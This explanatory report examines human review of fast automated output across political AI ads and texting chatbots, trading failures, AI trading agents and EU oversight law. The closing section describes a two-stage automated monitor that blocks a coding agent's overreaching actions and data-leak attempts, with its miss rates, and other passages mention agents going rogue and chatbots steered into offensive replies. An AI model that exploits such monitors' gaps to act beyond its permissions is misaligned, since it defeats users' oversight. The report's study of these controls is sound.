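By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research lab that tracks political advertising, had counted 164 ads made at least partly with AI in the 2026 US midterm campaign (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*). By mid-October, it had counted 220 (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Spending on these ads had reached at least $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 that the lab identified in the 2024 cycle. That was still little more than 1% of all campaign advertising spending, which the tracking firm AdImpact put at over $10 billion in October.

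The true number is almost certainly higher, because AI use is often hard to detect and many advertisers don't disclose it. Consultants also use AI for work that viewers never see, such as drafting scripts and fundraising emails. In a survey by their professional association, 83% of political professionals said they used AI for work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier.

Campaigns like AI's lower cost and shorter production time. A spokesperson for the Republicans' Senate campaign committee told NOTUS that AI could save "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work". Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans call the ads cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. Campaigns & Elections' *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* describes the change in production time as "from weeks to hours" and predicts that a campaign that used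 to make two or three main ads will make dozens of variations. There is little reason to doubt that the savings exist, but their size is uncertain because most of these claims come from people with an interest in the technology's success.

When ads are produced faster, a check that takes the same time as before seems longer to the people waiting for it. Suppose lawyers and researchers need one working day to review an ad. If production takes three weeks, the check adds one day to fifteen working days. If production takes four hours, the check takes twice as long as making the ad, and a campaign that wants to answer an attack the same evening will be tempted to skip it.

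Volume is a much smaller problem for ads than for chatbots. If each of the 220 ads lasted 30 seconds, one person could watch them all in under two hours. Checking 36 versions of an ad, each with three local facts that take two minutes apiece, would take less than four hours. Advertisers spent an average of more than $600,000 on each of the 220 ads, presumably mostly on airtime, so a day of checking would add very little to the cost. A campaign that skips reviewing such an ad probably lacks time or patience rather than staff.

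A campaign's internal review also can't be expected to stop an ad that the campaign wants to run. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign distributed a video in which his opponent, James Talarico, appears to sit at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis. The video quotes Talarico's past remarks, Dale Leal reports, but the scene is artificial. A notice 20 seconds in discloses that AI generated some of the video. The notice suggests that somebody thought about what the ad needed before it went out, and the campaign released it as intended.

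Voters may judge such ads very differently. Greenwood reports a survey in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to show an opponent saying something they never said. But a reviewer who works for the campaign mainly protects it from problems such as lawsuits and embarrassing mistakes. The reviewer could catch most of those problems and still let through everything that an opponent or a voter would call misleading.

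Only 27% of the 220 ads carried a disclaimer about AI. Thirty states require one in at least some circumstances, so some of the unlabeled ads may have run legally in other states. The figure is weak evidence of whether anyone reviewed the ads, because a campaign can check an ad thoroughly without labeling it, or add the label and check nothing else.

### An ad-maker who slowed down

Trent Wisecup, a creative director who makes political campaign ads, writes in *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026) that he used to produce a script a client could approve in about five minutes, and that AI has added "significant hours" to his working week.

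For big campaigns, he puts each script through Google's Gemini, which he has trained on 125 of his award-winning ads, and keeps revising until it gives a top grade. Because AI models tend to flatter their users, he then asks Anthropic's Claude to grade the same script. On important projects he also tests the ad on simulated focus groups, including a panel of two invented voters who represent the men and women his candidate needs to win over. He says he takes criticism better from a machine than from a colleague, and so revises more.

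Wisecup's account is good evidence that AI doesn't force anyone to work faster, since an ad-maker can spend the time it saves on more drafts. But he says most political agencies use AI to do their usual work faster, so by his own description he is an exception. He was also working at 4:12 in the morning with no deadline and no client waiting, which is rare in the last week of a campaign.

He describes using the extra hours to improve the ads with quality grades and reactions from simulated voters, but doesn't mention checking claims against sources. An ad could get top marks from both models and still give the wrong year for an opponent's vote. Simulated voters might even rate the incorrect version higher if it made the attack sharper. He could easily add a factual check to his method, and would presumably have time for one, since he is willing to revise a script all night.

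### A person for every text

In peer-to-peer texting, software supplies a list of phone numbers and a prepared message, and a person presses Send for each recipient. Josh Justice, chief executive of the texting platform Peerly, told NPR that political use grew quickly in 2020, when campaigns were struggling to reach voters by phone or at the door.

The design partly reflects a 2020 ruling by the Federal Communications Commission, which exempts a platform from the restrictions on automatic dialling if a person has to send every message by hand, no matter how quickly. CallHub gives a rate of several hundred opening messages an hour. At 500 an hour, the sender has about 7 seconds for each message.

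The sender doesn't really need more time for each text, because the opening message is the same for everyone and one careful reading before the first text is enough. After that, sending each text by hand doesn't improve accuracy. At 500 texts an hour, volunteers would need 2,200 hours for a mailing the size of Wisconsin's, which had 1.1 million texts. If they spent those hours on the 10,000 or so voters who wrote back, each voter would get about 13 minutes of a volunteer's time, enough to read the question, look up the answer and check the reply.

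This comparison makes human review look somewhat easier than it would be. Volunteers can send opening texts at any time, but replies arrive in bursts and voters expect a prompt answer. More people may also reply. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond. At that rate, 1.1 million recipients would produce 55,000 to 110,000 responses, and the time available for each would drop to about 1 to 2.5 minutes.

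Santalucia's own totals suggest a lower rate. His company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both rates may be right if the company texted the same people several times or doesn't count a short refusal as a conversation. A campaign should find out which explanation applies when planning how many reviewers it needs, because the answer could change that number by a factor of five or more.

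### Replies nobody reads first

In most campaigns, a person still sends the opening texts, which are identical, while AI is taking over the replies to voters, which differ from one voter to the next. People are therefore most involved in sending the messages that have the least to check.

AI texting companies present this as an advantage. Aaron Sheeks, the chief executive of Akillion, told NPR that campaigns get a "trained AI employee" that can discuss police reform, education or taxes with voters. His company's IONCandidate service is designed to skip review of ordinary replies. Convos had 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026. By July 2026, it had signed up roughly half that number.

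Long conversations would be the hardest to review. Santalucia says that 10 to 20% of the people who respond exchange ten or more texts, and that some talk to the company's agent for hours. A reviewer who saw only the latest reply might not notice that it contradicted an earlier one, or that the voter had been steering the chatbot towards an offensive statement. Such a statement would be especially damaging if the chatbot spoke in the candidate's voice. Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of the progressive texting company Scale to Win, cites the risk of such steering and the chance of false information as reasons he thinks the risks of generative AI outweigh the benefits.

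Rifkin and Justice both run traditional texting companies, so they compete with AI services. Justice accepts using AI to analyse data and guide volunteers, but thinks it unethical to let it talk to voters and says a disclaimer would only partly solve the problem. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. A voter who knows this may double-check an important answer, but someone who asks a campaign for the registration deadline probably doesn't want to look it up. The disclosure also doesn't ensure that a person reviews the chatbot's answers before voters see them.

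The critics describe risks but give no examples of wrong answers that reached voters. That is only weak evidence that there were none. Companies that sell AI texting say their clients prefer not to be named, partly because they don't know how the public will react. Errors in texts are also harder to notice. Anyone looking at Politico's homepage could see the misspelled name, but a false registration deadline sent to one phone becomes public only if the voter discovers the mistake and tells someone.

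## Trading: official investigations of failed checks

Most accounts of failed review in newsrooms and campaigns come from people with a stake in the dispute. In trading, regulators can examine a firm's records after a serious failure, so we know almost minute by minute what the software did and how people responded in two incidents. Neither incident involved a language model, but in both the software acted much faster than staff could follow.

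### A typing error worth $444 billion

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for quantity instead of the one for value. The software treated this as 58 million units of a share index, at about $7,684 each, and built a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the bank and described these events in its *Final Notice* (2024).

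The trader did check the total, but in a field whose data feed was down. The software substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked about right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, which traders can't override. Most were soft warnings, and the trader overrode all of these with one click, without reading the whole list. Reading it would have taken about 24 minutes at two seconds a line. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's other main bank regulator, the warning about the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and gave no total because the market data was missing.

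Both regulators criticise the pop-up's design, and the FCA says good pop-ups help traders to pause and reflect. A clearer first warning might have helped, but the trader also clicked OK on a second pop-up. It plainly showed the value of the remaining orders in a short table as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times too large.

Habituation may be part of the explanation. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said traders often saw this kind of pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. That year the bank's internal auditors found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

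Automatic controls did much better than people:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejected | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. The trading algorithm also spread its sales over the day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after trading began. Even so, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close during the sales, and the bank lost $48 million.

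The staff monitoring for such errors didn't catch this one. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about large orders had appeared on a monitoring screen. The team that normally watched the screen was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate the alerts. That desk was answering clients' questions about the falling market, calling other desks and checking the news to find the cause. Software at a second monitoring team filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader found the mistake on a separate risk screen, which showed the bank $800 million short when it should have been more than $1 billion long.

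### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces a software failure at the American broker Knight Capital to an update shortly before 1 August 2012. A technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers, and the eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a setting that had once switched on this old code, so orders with that setting started it again on the eighth server.

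The old code was supposed to stop trading once it filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million.

Nobody can review 1,500 trades a second, but Knight had missed two chances to find the fault before trading began. The SEC says that double-checking the update could have revealed the server it had missed. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old code. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had nearly an hour and a half to act, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

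When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring program gave no alarms, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind when volume was high. The account also held positions from several sources, which made the cause hard to find. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those began running the old code too. More people watching the screen would probably not have helped much without clear instructions on when to disconnect the system.

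The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales. At the average pace at which those positions built up, the account would have reached its limit in about a second.

### A false tweet and the programs that read it

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama had been injured. Share indexes fell by about 1% within minutes, according to KQED, which cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value. Prices recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the report. Gandel (2013) notes in *Tweet Retreat* that the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted nearly this sequence of events about a year earlier.

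Many analysts blamed the fall on programs that scan news and social media and trade on what they find. If they were right, the tweet led these programs to sell before anyone could check it. But this explanation rests on analysts' opinions and price charts, without the kind of trading records that regulators had for Citigroup and Knight. The University at Buffalo (2015), describing research on the episode, acknowledges that nobody knows for sure what caused the fall.

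The timing gives some reason to doubt that programs sold on the tweet alone. Brown reports in *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)* that his own charts show selling began about two minutes after the tweet. A program that trades on headlines would normally react far sooner. People may have sold first, or the programs may have waited for a further signal, such as falling prices or some of the 4,000 retweets that followed within five minutes.

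Two minutes would also have been long enough to check the story. It never appeared on the agency's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, so anyone with access to the wire could have seen that something was wrong. The retweets all repeated a single source, so they did not confirm the story, though they might have looked as if they did.

Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* points out that the trading algorithms worked as intended, which makes this case quite different from the other two. The sell orders may have been normal in size and price, and wrong only because the news behind them was false.

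### Limits instead of approvals

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that stop certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders with an implausible price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The rule does not require a person to approve every order, but a broker's chief executive has to certify the controls every year.

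The EU has similar rules in MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, and in a technical standard called RTS 6. They require limits on orders, real-time monitoring with alerts within seconds, and a kill switch that lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price movement. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 during the day normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes. The fall after the false tweet was much too small to trigger this pause.

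Under these rules, people still choose the limits, test the software, investigate alerts and decide when to use the kill switch. They can set the limits and run the tests before trading starts, so deadline pressure no longer affects the most important decisions.

Adding a human doesn't exempt a firm from the EU's algorithmic trading rules. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* summarises guidance from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, that trading generally counts as algorithmic if software sets any detail of the order, even when people intervene. Under American texting law, by contrast, having a person press Send can be enough for an exemption.

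### How well the limits work

Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but its London desk had none. The New York limit was $4 billion by the time of the incident, and the basket was 111 times that size. The FCA concluded that such a block would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup introduced the same limit in London 11 days after the error.

But a $4 billion limit catches only very large mistakes. It is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell and almost three times what the bank sold by accident. If the trader had typed an extra zero in the right field, the resulting $580 million basket would have passed. A lower limit would catch more errors but also block more genuine orders.

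In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup loosened a control that suspended trading in a share if its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. The bank raised the threshold to 15%. That may have been sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed the change until after the 2022 error, during which the control suspended only 8 orders.

The Prudential Regulation Authority found other lapses. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed one size limit about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. In May 2021, the bank's software generated more than a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second, because a bug had switched off the check for duplicate orders. The exchange noticed the unusual activity, but the bank's monitoring staff received no alert because the disabled check was supposed to send it.

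Limits can also cause losses. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff split the purchase and resent part of it in time, but did not see that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price and cost the bank $2.7 million. A kill switch can leave a similar problem because it cancels only the orders that haven't gone through, and Knight still had to get rid of everything it had bought.

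It is harder to say how often limits work, because the errors they stop, like those newspaper editors catch, rarely become public. The evidence that limits work comes mainly from reconstructing failures, but it is fairly convincing for an error as large as Citigroup's.

A rule doesn't guarantee good limits. Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight, whose compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. Knight was the first firm the SEC (2013) penalised under the rule. In Europe, regulators checked firms' pre-trade controls in 2024 after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, according to Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps*. In its guidance, ESMA (2026) listed these controls among the areas where national supervisors' practices still differed.

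### AI agents with brokerage accounts

Some brokers now apply the same idea to AI agents. In May 2026, Robinhood began letting its American customers connect their own agents to a separate account for trading shares (Robinhood, 2026). The balance of that account is a hard limit on what an agent can spend. Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade the agent makes, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap.

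An agent may preview an order when the customer asks for a particular trade, but it can also trade without approval, in which case the customer reviews trades only after they happen. Robinhood warns that AI strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time" and says it does not supervise the agents. Customers can choose to approve every purchase made with the credit card for agents, which Robinhood launched at the same time.

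The balance limits what one customer can lose, but it would not stop thousands of agents that had read the same false report from selling at once. Foster and Sherman (2026), writing to the SEC with other House Democrats, raised this kind of herding and asked whether agents might act on rumours or invented information. They also asked whether the SEC had required limits on order size or procedures for approving trades. Their letter cites no actual incident. They requested answers by 31 July, but *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported no public response as of 13 August.

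FINRA, which oversees American brokers, identifies a risk that AI agents will carry out regulated actions unsupervised, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI* (2025). But FINRA creates no new requirements for agents in its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* and reminds firms that existing rules apply whatever technology they use.

Professional traders are more cautious about trading agents than Robinhood is. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* that they consider such agents "a long way off", partly because an agent might go rogue. They also have jobs to protect. Ordinary customers may use agents before the professionals do, though they probably have less time and equipment for watching an agent.

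### What an order has that a message lacks

A campaign could borrow several of these controls. It could cap how many voters its chatbot talks to in an hour, block repeated texts to someone who hasn't answered, and give staff a button that stops all replies. It could also have a second person check the chatbot's material before launch, as Knight should have done with its servers. If the cap were 500 voters an hour, a wrong registration date that staff caught after an hour would have reached at most 500 voters.

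But a campaign can't use a cap to check whether a message is true. Software can compare any order's price and size with a limit, whatever the reason for the trade. Citigroup's basket was over 7,600 times too large, whereas a wrong registration date may differ from the right one by a single digit. A campaign could hold back messages that a model scores as probably false, but the model would make the same kind of errors as the hate speech classifiers that platforms use.

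Trading errors also show up in a firm's own accounts. The Citigroup trader discovered the mistake after 11 minutes because the bank's position was obviously wrong. A campaign would not discover a wrong date from its message counts, and it has less reason to look for one because the error mostly harms the voter. Knight lost $460 million from its own mistake, a far stronger warning to other brokers than the SEC's $12 million penalty.

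The false tweet is the most similar of the three cases to a misleading campaign message, and limits on orders would probably have helped least in that case. If each program sold a normal amount at the going price, its orders would have passed every check. Limits could still have capped each firm's losses, but preventing the sales would have required checking the claim itself, for example against the agency's news wire. That requires an independent source, and waiting for one uses up the time that news-trading programs are meant to save.

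## What has been tried to keep review working

Limits on volume can reduce how far a false message spreads, but someone still has to notice that it is false. The most common remedy is a law or policy that requires organisations to have a human reviewer. Researchers have also tested ways to make reviewers more careful, and some companies now use software for the first check.

### A duty to have an overseer

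*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The high-risk category also includes systems meant to influence how people vote, if voters see the output directly. A chatbot that texted European voters about candidates would probably count.

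Under *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

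Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the supplier to provide the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely on it too much. But people who know about the bias can still be prone to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the supplier of a texting service can warn a campaign's staff about the bias, but the campaign decides how many replies each of them has to approve in an hour. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose competent overseers and support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per item, a maximum workload or a catch rate.

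These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for the Act's other high-risk group, mainly AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

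### A label or a review

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required anyone who uses AI to write published text that informs the public about matters of public interest to disclose it. Disclosure isn't required if a person has reviewed the text or had editorial control over it, and somebody also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The law therefore lets a publisher skip review if it discloses the use of AI.

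Publishers that want to leave the label off must meet a fairly demanding standard. *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), published on 20 July, defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. It isn't enough to check the spelling, run an automated review, approve the text quickly without real engagement or merely have an editorial policy. If AI changes the substance after the editor has signed off, the publisher loses the exemption.

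This definition rules out nominal review, at least on paper. If EU law had applied to Politico's convention summaries, they would have needed a label because nobody had to approve them before publication. The Sacramento Bee's article might not have needed one if its reviewers had checked the facts, even though they missed an error.

The rule covers only published text, and text counts as published only if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. The European Commission gives the example of a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, which the rule does not cover. It probably does not cover a chatbot's reply to one voter's question either, although Article 50 separately requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to AI. The exemption therefore gives a newspaper a reason to review its articles but gives a campaign no reason to review thousands of texts written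 for individual voters.

Companies that break the rules can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. But an inspector couldn't tell from the approval records whether a review was only nominal, and would have to recheck a sample of the approved articles or ask to see the reviewer's notes.

### Green's objection

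Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks duties like these can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. A government agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that an official will catch its mistakes. The promise of oversight creates a false sense of security and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

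The effect of a duty to have a human check decisions depends largely on what the agency would do without it. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 wrong decisions a month and the official catches 20. If the agency would otherwise have used the algorithm with nobody checking, the duty prevents 20 wrong decisions. If the agency could adopt the algorithm only because it promised a human check, the duty helped cause the other 80, minus the mistakes officials would have made on their own.

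One reply to Green is that the law could require better oversight. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, say that rules requiring human oversight should also define the conditions under which it works, though they concede that research can't yet clearly identify those conditions. Article 14 offers a starting point because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". If overseers miss most of the errors in a realistic test, a regulator could argue that the system doesn't comply. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* discusses such empirical testing.

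Such tests would meet part of Green's demand, since he also wants evidence that oversight works. But Article 14 sets no pass mark, and a supplier could test its system with rested reviewers and a short queue. Green's objection is strong as long as an organisation can satisfy the duty by naming a reviewer.

### Deciding first, or having to wait

Researchers have tried to make people think about a case before they accept the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested three ways of doing this with 199 people and a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited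 more.

Deciding first also did fairly well against a clock in the alien-medicine puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, although it took longer.

A forced delay makes less sense when the deadline is tight. If a campaign promises replies within 30 seconds, a ten-second pause uses up a third of the time. A reviewer with 300 messages a day would also spend 50 minutes waiting. The pause wastes much less time if the reviewer can use it to read the voter's question before the suggested reply appears, but a reviewer who has stopped paying attention can wait ten seconds without reading anything.

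### Warnings about machine error

A warning would be a useful remedy if it worked reliably, because it takes only a few seconds to read. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments in which people sorted 60 images of fictitious tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. An AI suggested an answer for each image. Its suggestion was wrong for 10 images, all of the same kind, with a 60/40 split between the two colours. In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong. In the other two, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

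The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer on the images where the AI was wrong:

| Experiment | Participants in total | Warned | Not warned | No AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 175 | 13% | 29% | |
| Second | 198 | 17% | 30% | |
| Third | 243 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The warning seemed to cut errors by about half in the first two experiments but made no significant difference in the third, which used the same wording as the second. In the last two experiments combined, error rates were roughly 24% with the warning and 32% without it. A modest benefit seems the most reasonable estimate.

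People working without AI advice made almost no mistakes on these images. When the AI advised people, about a third of their answers were wrong, whether or not they had read a warning, even though anyone could have checked the advice by looking at the picture. The warning did seem to help once the AI was gone. On the same kind of image, people who had read it then got 15% wrong, compared with 24% for those who had not.

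Wording may matter too. In the first experiment, a third group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, the same information put positively. Their own error rate was 20%, which did not differ significantly from that of either other group. Unwarned participants followed the bad advice more often in the second half of the assisted task than in the first, while those who had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong stayed cautious. This suggests that a warning can slow habituation, but in the third experiment errors rose in the warned group as well.

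### Telling reviewers that they are responsible

*Check the box!* (2023) compared a warning about errors with a reminder of responsibility. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played recruiters choosing five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard scored the applicants, but in each round it overrated two unsuitable people and underrated a good one. One group read that similar systems make errors and that they should check the scores. A second group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A control group read only how the dashboard worked.

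The warned participants checked more, opening about 15 pages of detailed scores in the first round, compared with 8 in the control group. But they did not choose significantly better applicants. All three groups got more than four of the five choices right on average, so there wasn't much room for improvement. In the second round, the warned participants' extra checking was mostly of interview transcripts, while the dashboard's mistakes were visible on the applicants' profile pages. A warning about where errors tend to occur might have worked better.

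The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. This is a little worrying, because reviewers asked by their organisation whether the warning had helped would probably say yes, even if they were catching no more errors.

The reminder of responsibility had no clear effect on checking or choices. Older flight-simulator research by Skitka's group, which *Check the box!* cites, found less automation bias when people were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because students who have to explain a choice can prepare a plausible explanation without checking more carefully, while people responsible for accuracy have a reason to find the errors. Participants in experiments also tend to expect to be evaluated whatever the instructions say, so the control group may have felt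 responsible too.

The researchers limited each round to ten minutes to imitate a busy workplace, but by the times they report, people used about seven minutes on average in the second round. The experiment therefore shows little about whether a warning or a sense of responsibility would help someone who really is short of time.

### Explanations, and arguments on both sides

Explanations from AI systems have helped people see when the system is wrong less than many designers hoped. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations helped, others in which they increased overreliance, and a 2024 meta-analysis that found no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. In Tatasciore and Loft's uncrewed-vehicle experiment, more transparent advice helped only partly under time pressure.

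An explanation normally supports the answer the system has already chosen, so a well-written one can make a wrong answer more convincing. An alternative is evaluative assistance, in which the system gives arguments for and against several answers and leaves the choice to the person.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 450 people in Germany. Each participant was shown a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and had to report the illegal posts under the right provision of German law. One group had no AI assistance, another saw a single suggested provision with a short explanation, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions. In both assisted groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

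| | One suggestion, explained | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Right provision when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The gain of 28 percentage points is among the largest from any of these remedies. It was greatest when the AI's answer was wrong but legally close to the right one, the kind of mistake a reviewer is most likely to miss. The researchers had also made the AI's arguments stronger for the wrong provision than for the right one.

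Whether evaluative assistance is better overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. People shown the arguments did about 5 points worse when the AI was right, though this could be chance. If both differences are real, the arguments produce more correct reports only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. Below that rate, a platform should show the single suggestion unless it cares more about people catching the AI's mistakes than about total accuracy.

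The extra 32 seconds could cause long delays in a busy team. Suppose one person handles these reports, each takes 204 seconds, and the work fills 80% of their time. A report then takes about 17 minutes on average from arrival to decision, by the simple queueing formula. At 236 seconds each, the work fills about 93% of their time and the average rises to 53 minutes. The platform could avoid most of this delay by showing the arguments only when the AI is unsure, which Sekwenz and colleagues also suggest.

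The experiment does not seem to have limited people's time, and reading arguments on several provisions may be impossible in 20 seconds. The researchers excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the results can't show whether the arguments led to more false alarms. People given the arguments chose better provisions but didn't write better reasons for their reports.

### Planted test items

Airport security has used planted test items for decades. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and afterwards tells the screener it was a test. The airport can then calculate each screener's catch rate, which it couldn't do from real weapons because there are too few of them.

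The tests may also keep screeners alert, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. In later experiments, the group reduced such misses by adding short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people got feedback.

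Reviewers of AI output would probably benefit too, but there is less direct evidence. *Check the box!* suggests programming deliberate errors into decision-support systems and pointing out the ones people miss, but it did not test this. It cites experiments in which people who had seen the system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. Anthropic's testers each saw only one planted command, so that study could not test whether repeated tests would improve their attention.

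If a campaign tests reviewers by adding three bad messages to the 300 that each checks in a day, their work increases by only 1%. After 20 working days, each reviewer has seen 60 test messages. For a reviewer who truly catches 60% of bad messages, the measured rate will usually fall between about 48% and 72%, so the campaign can identify someone who catches almost nothing but can't reliably rank the others. With a team of 190, a single day's 570 tests would estimate the average catch rate to within about 4 percentage points.

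The results apply only to the kinds of error that the organisation plants. Some kinds are much easier to catch than others, as the emissions experiment found, so a campaign that planted only wrong dates could measure a high catch rate while its reviewers missed most misleading statistics. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, or become so quick to object that they block more good messages. The software must hold back every test message, even if the reviewer approves it, or the campaign will send false information to voters.

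### Letting software check first

These measures leave the reviewer with at least as much to read as before. Pre-screening reduces the amount, similar to how platforms rank posts for moderators and brokers automatically block oversized orders.

The automated check in Claude Code decides which of the coding agent's actions can go ahead without asking the user. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, mostly skip the check. For the rest, an AI model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the model reasons about the case before making a final decision. When the check blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason so that it can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

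Anthropic reported these results in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented attempts to leak data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but also lets more bad actions through. To see why the company accepts this, suppose that one action in 1,000 is overreaching. Out of 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would stop about 9 of the 10 bad ones and 849 good ones, so only one block in 92 would be justified. Both stages together would stop about 8 bad actions and 40 good ones, so roughly one block in six would be justified. If the first stage ran alone, its false alarms would probably soon lead users to switch the check off.

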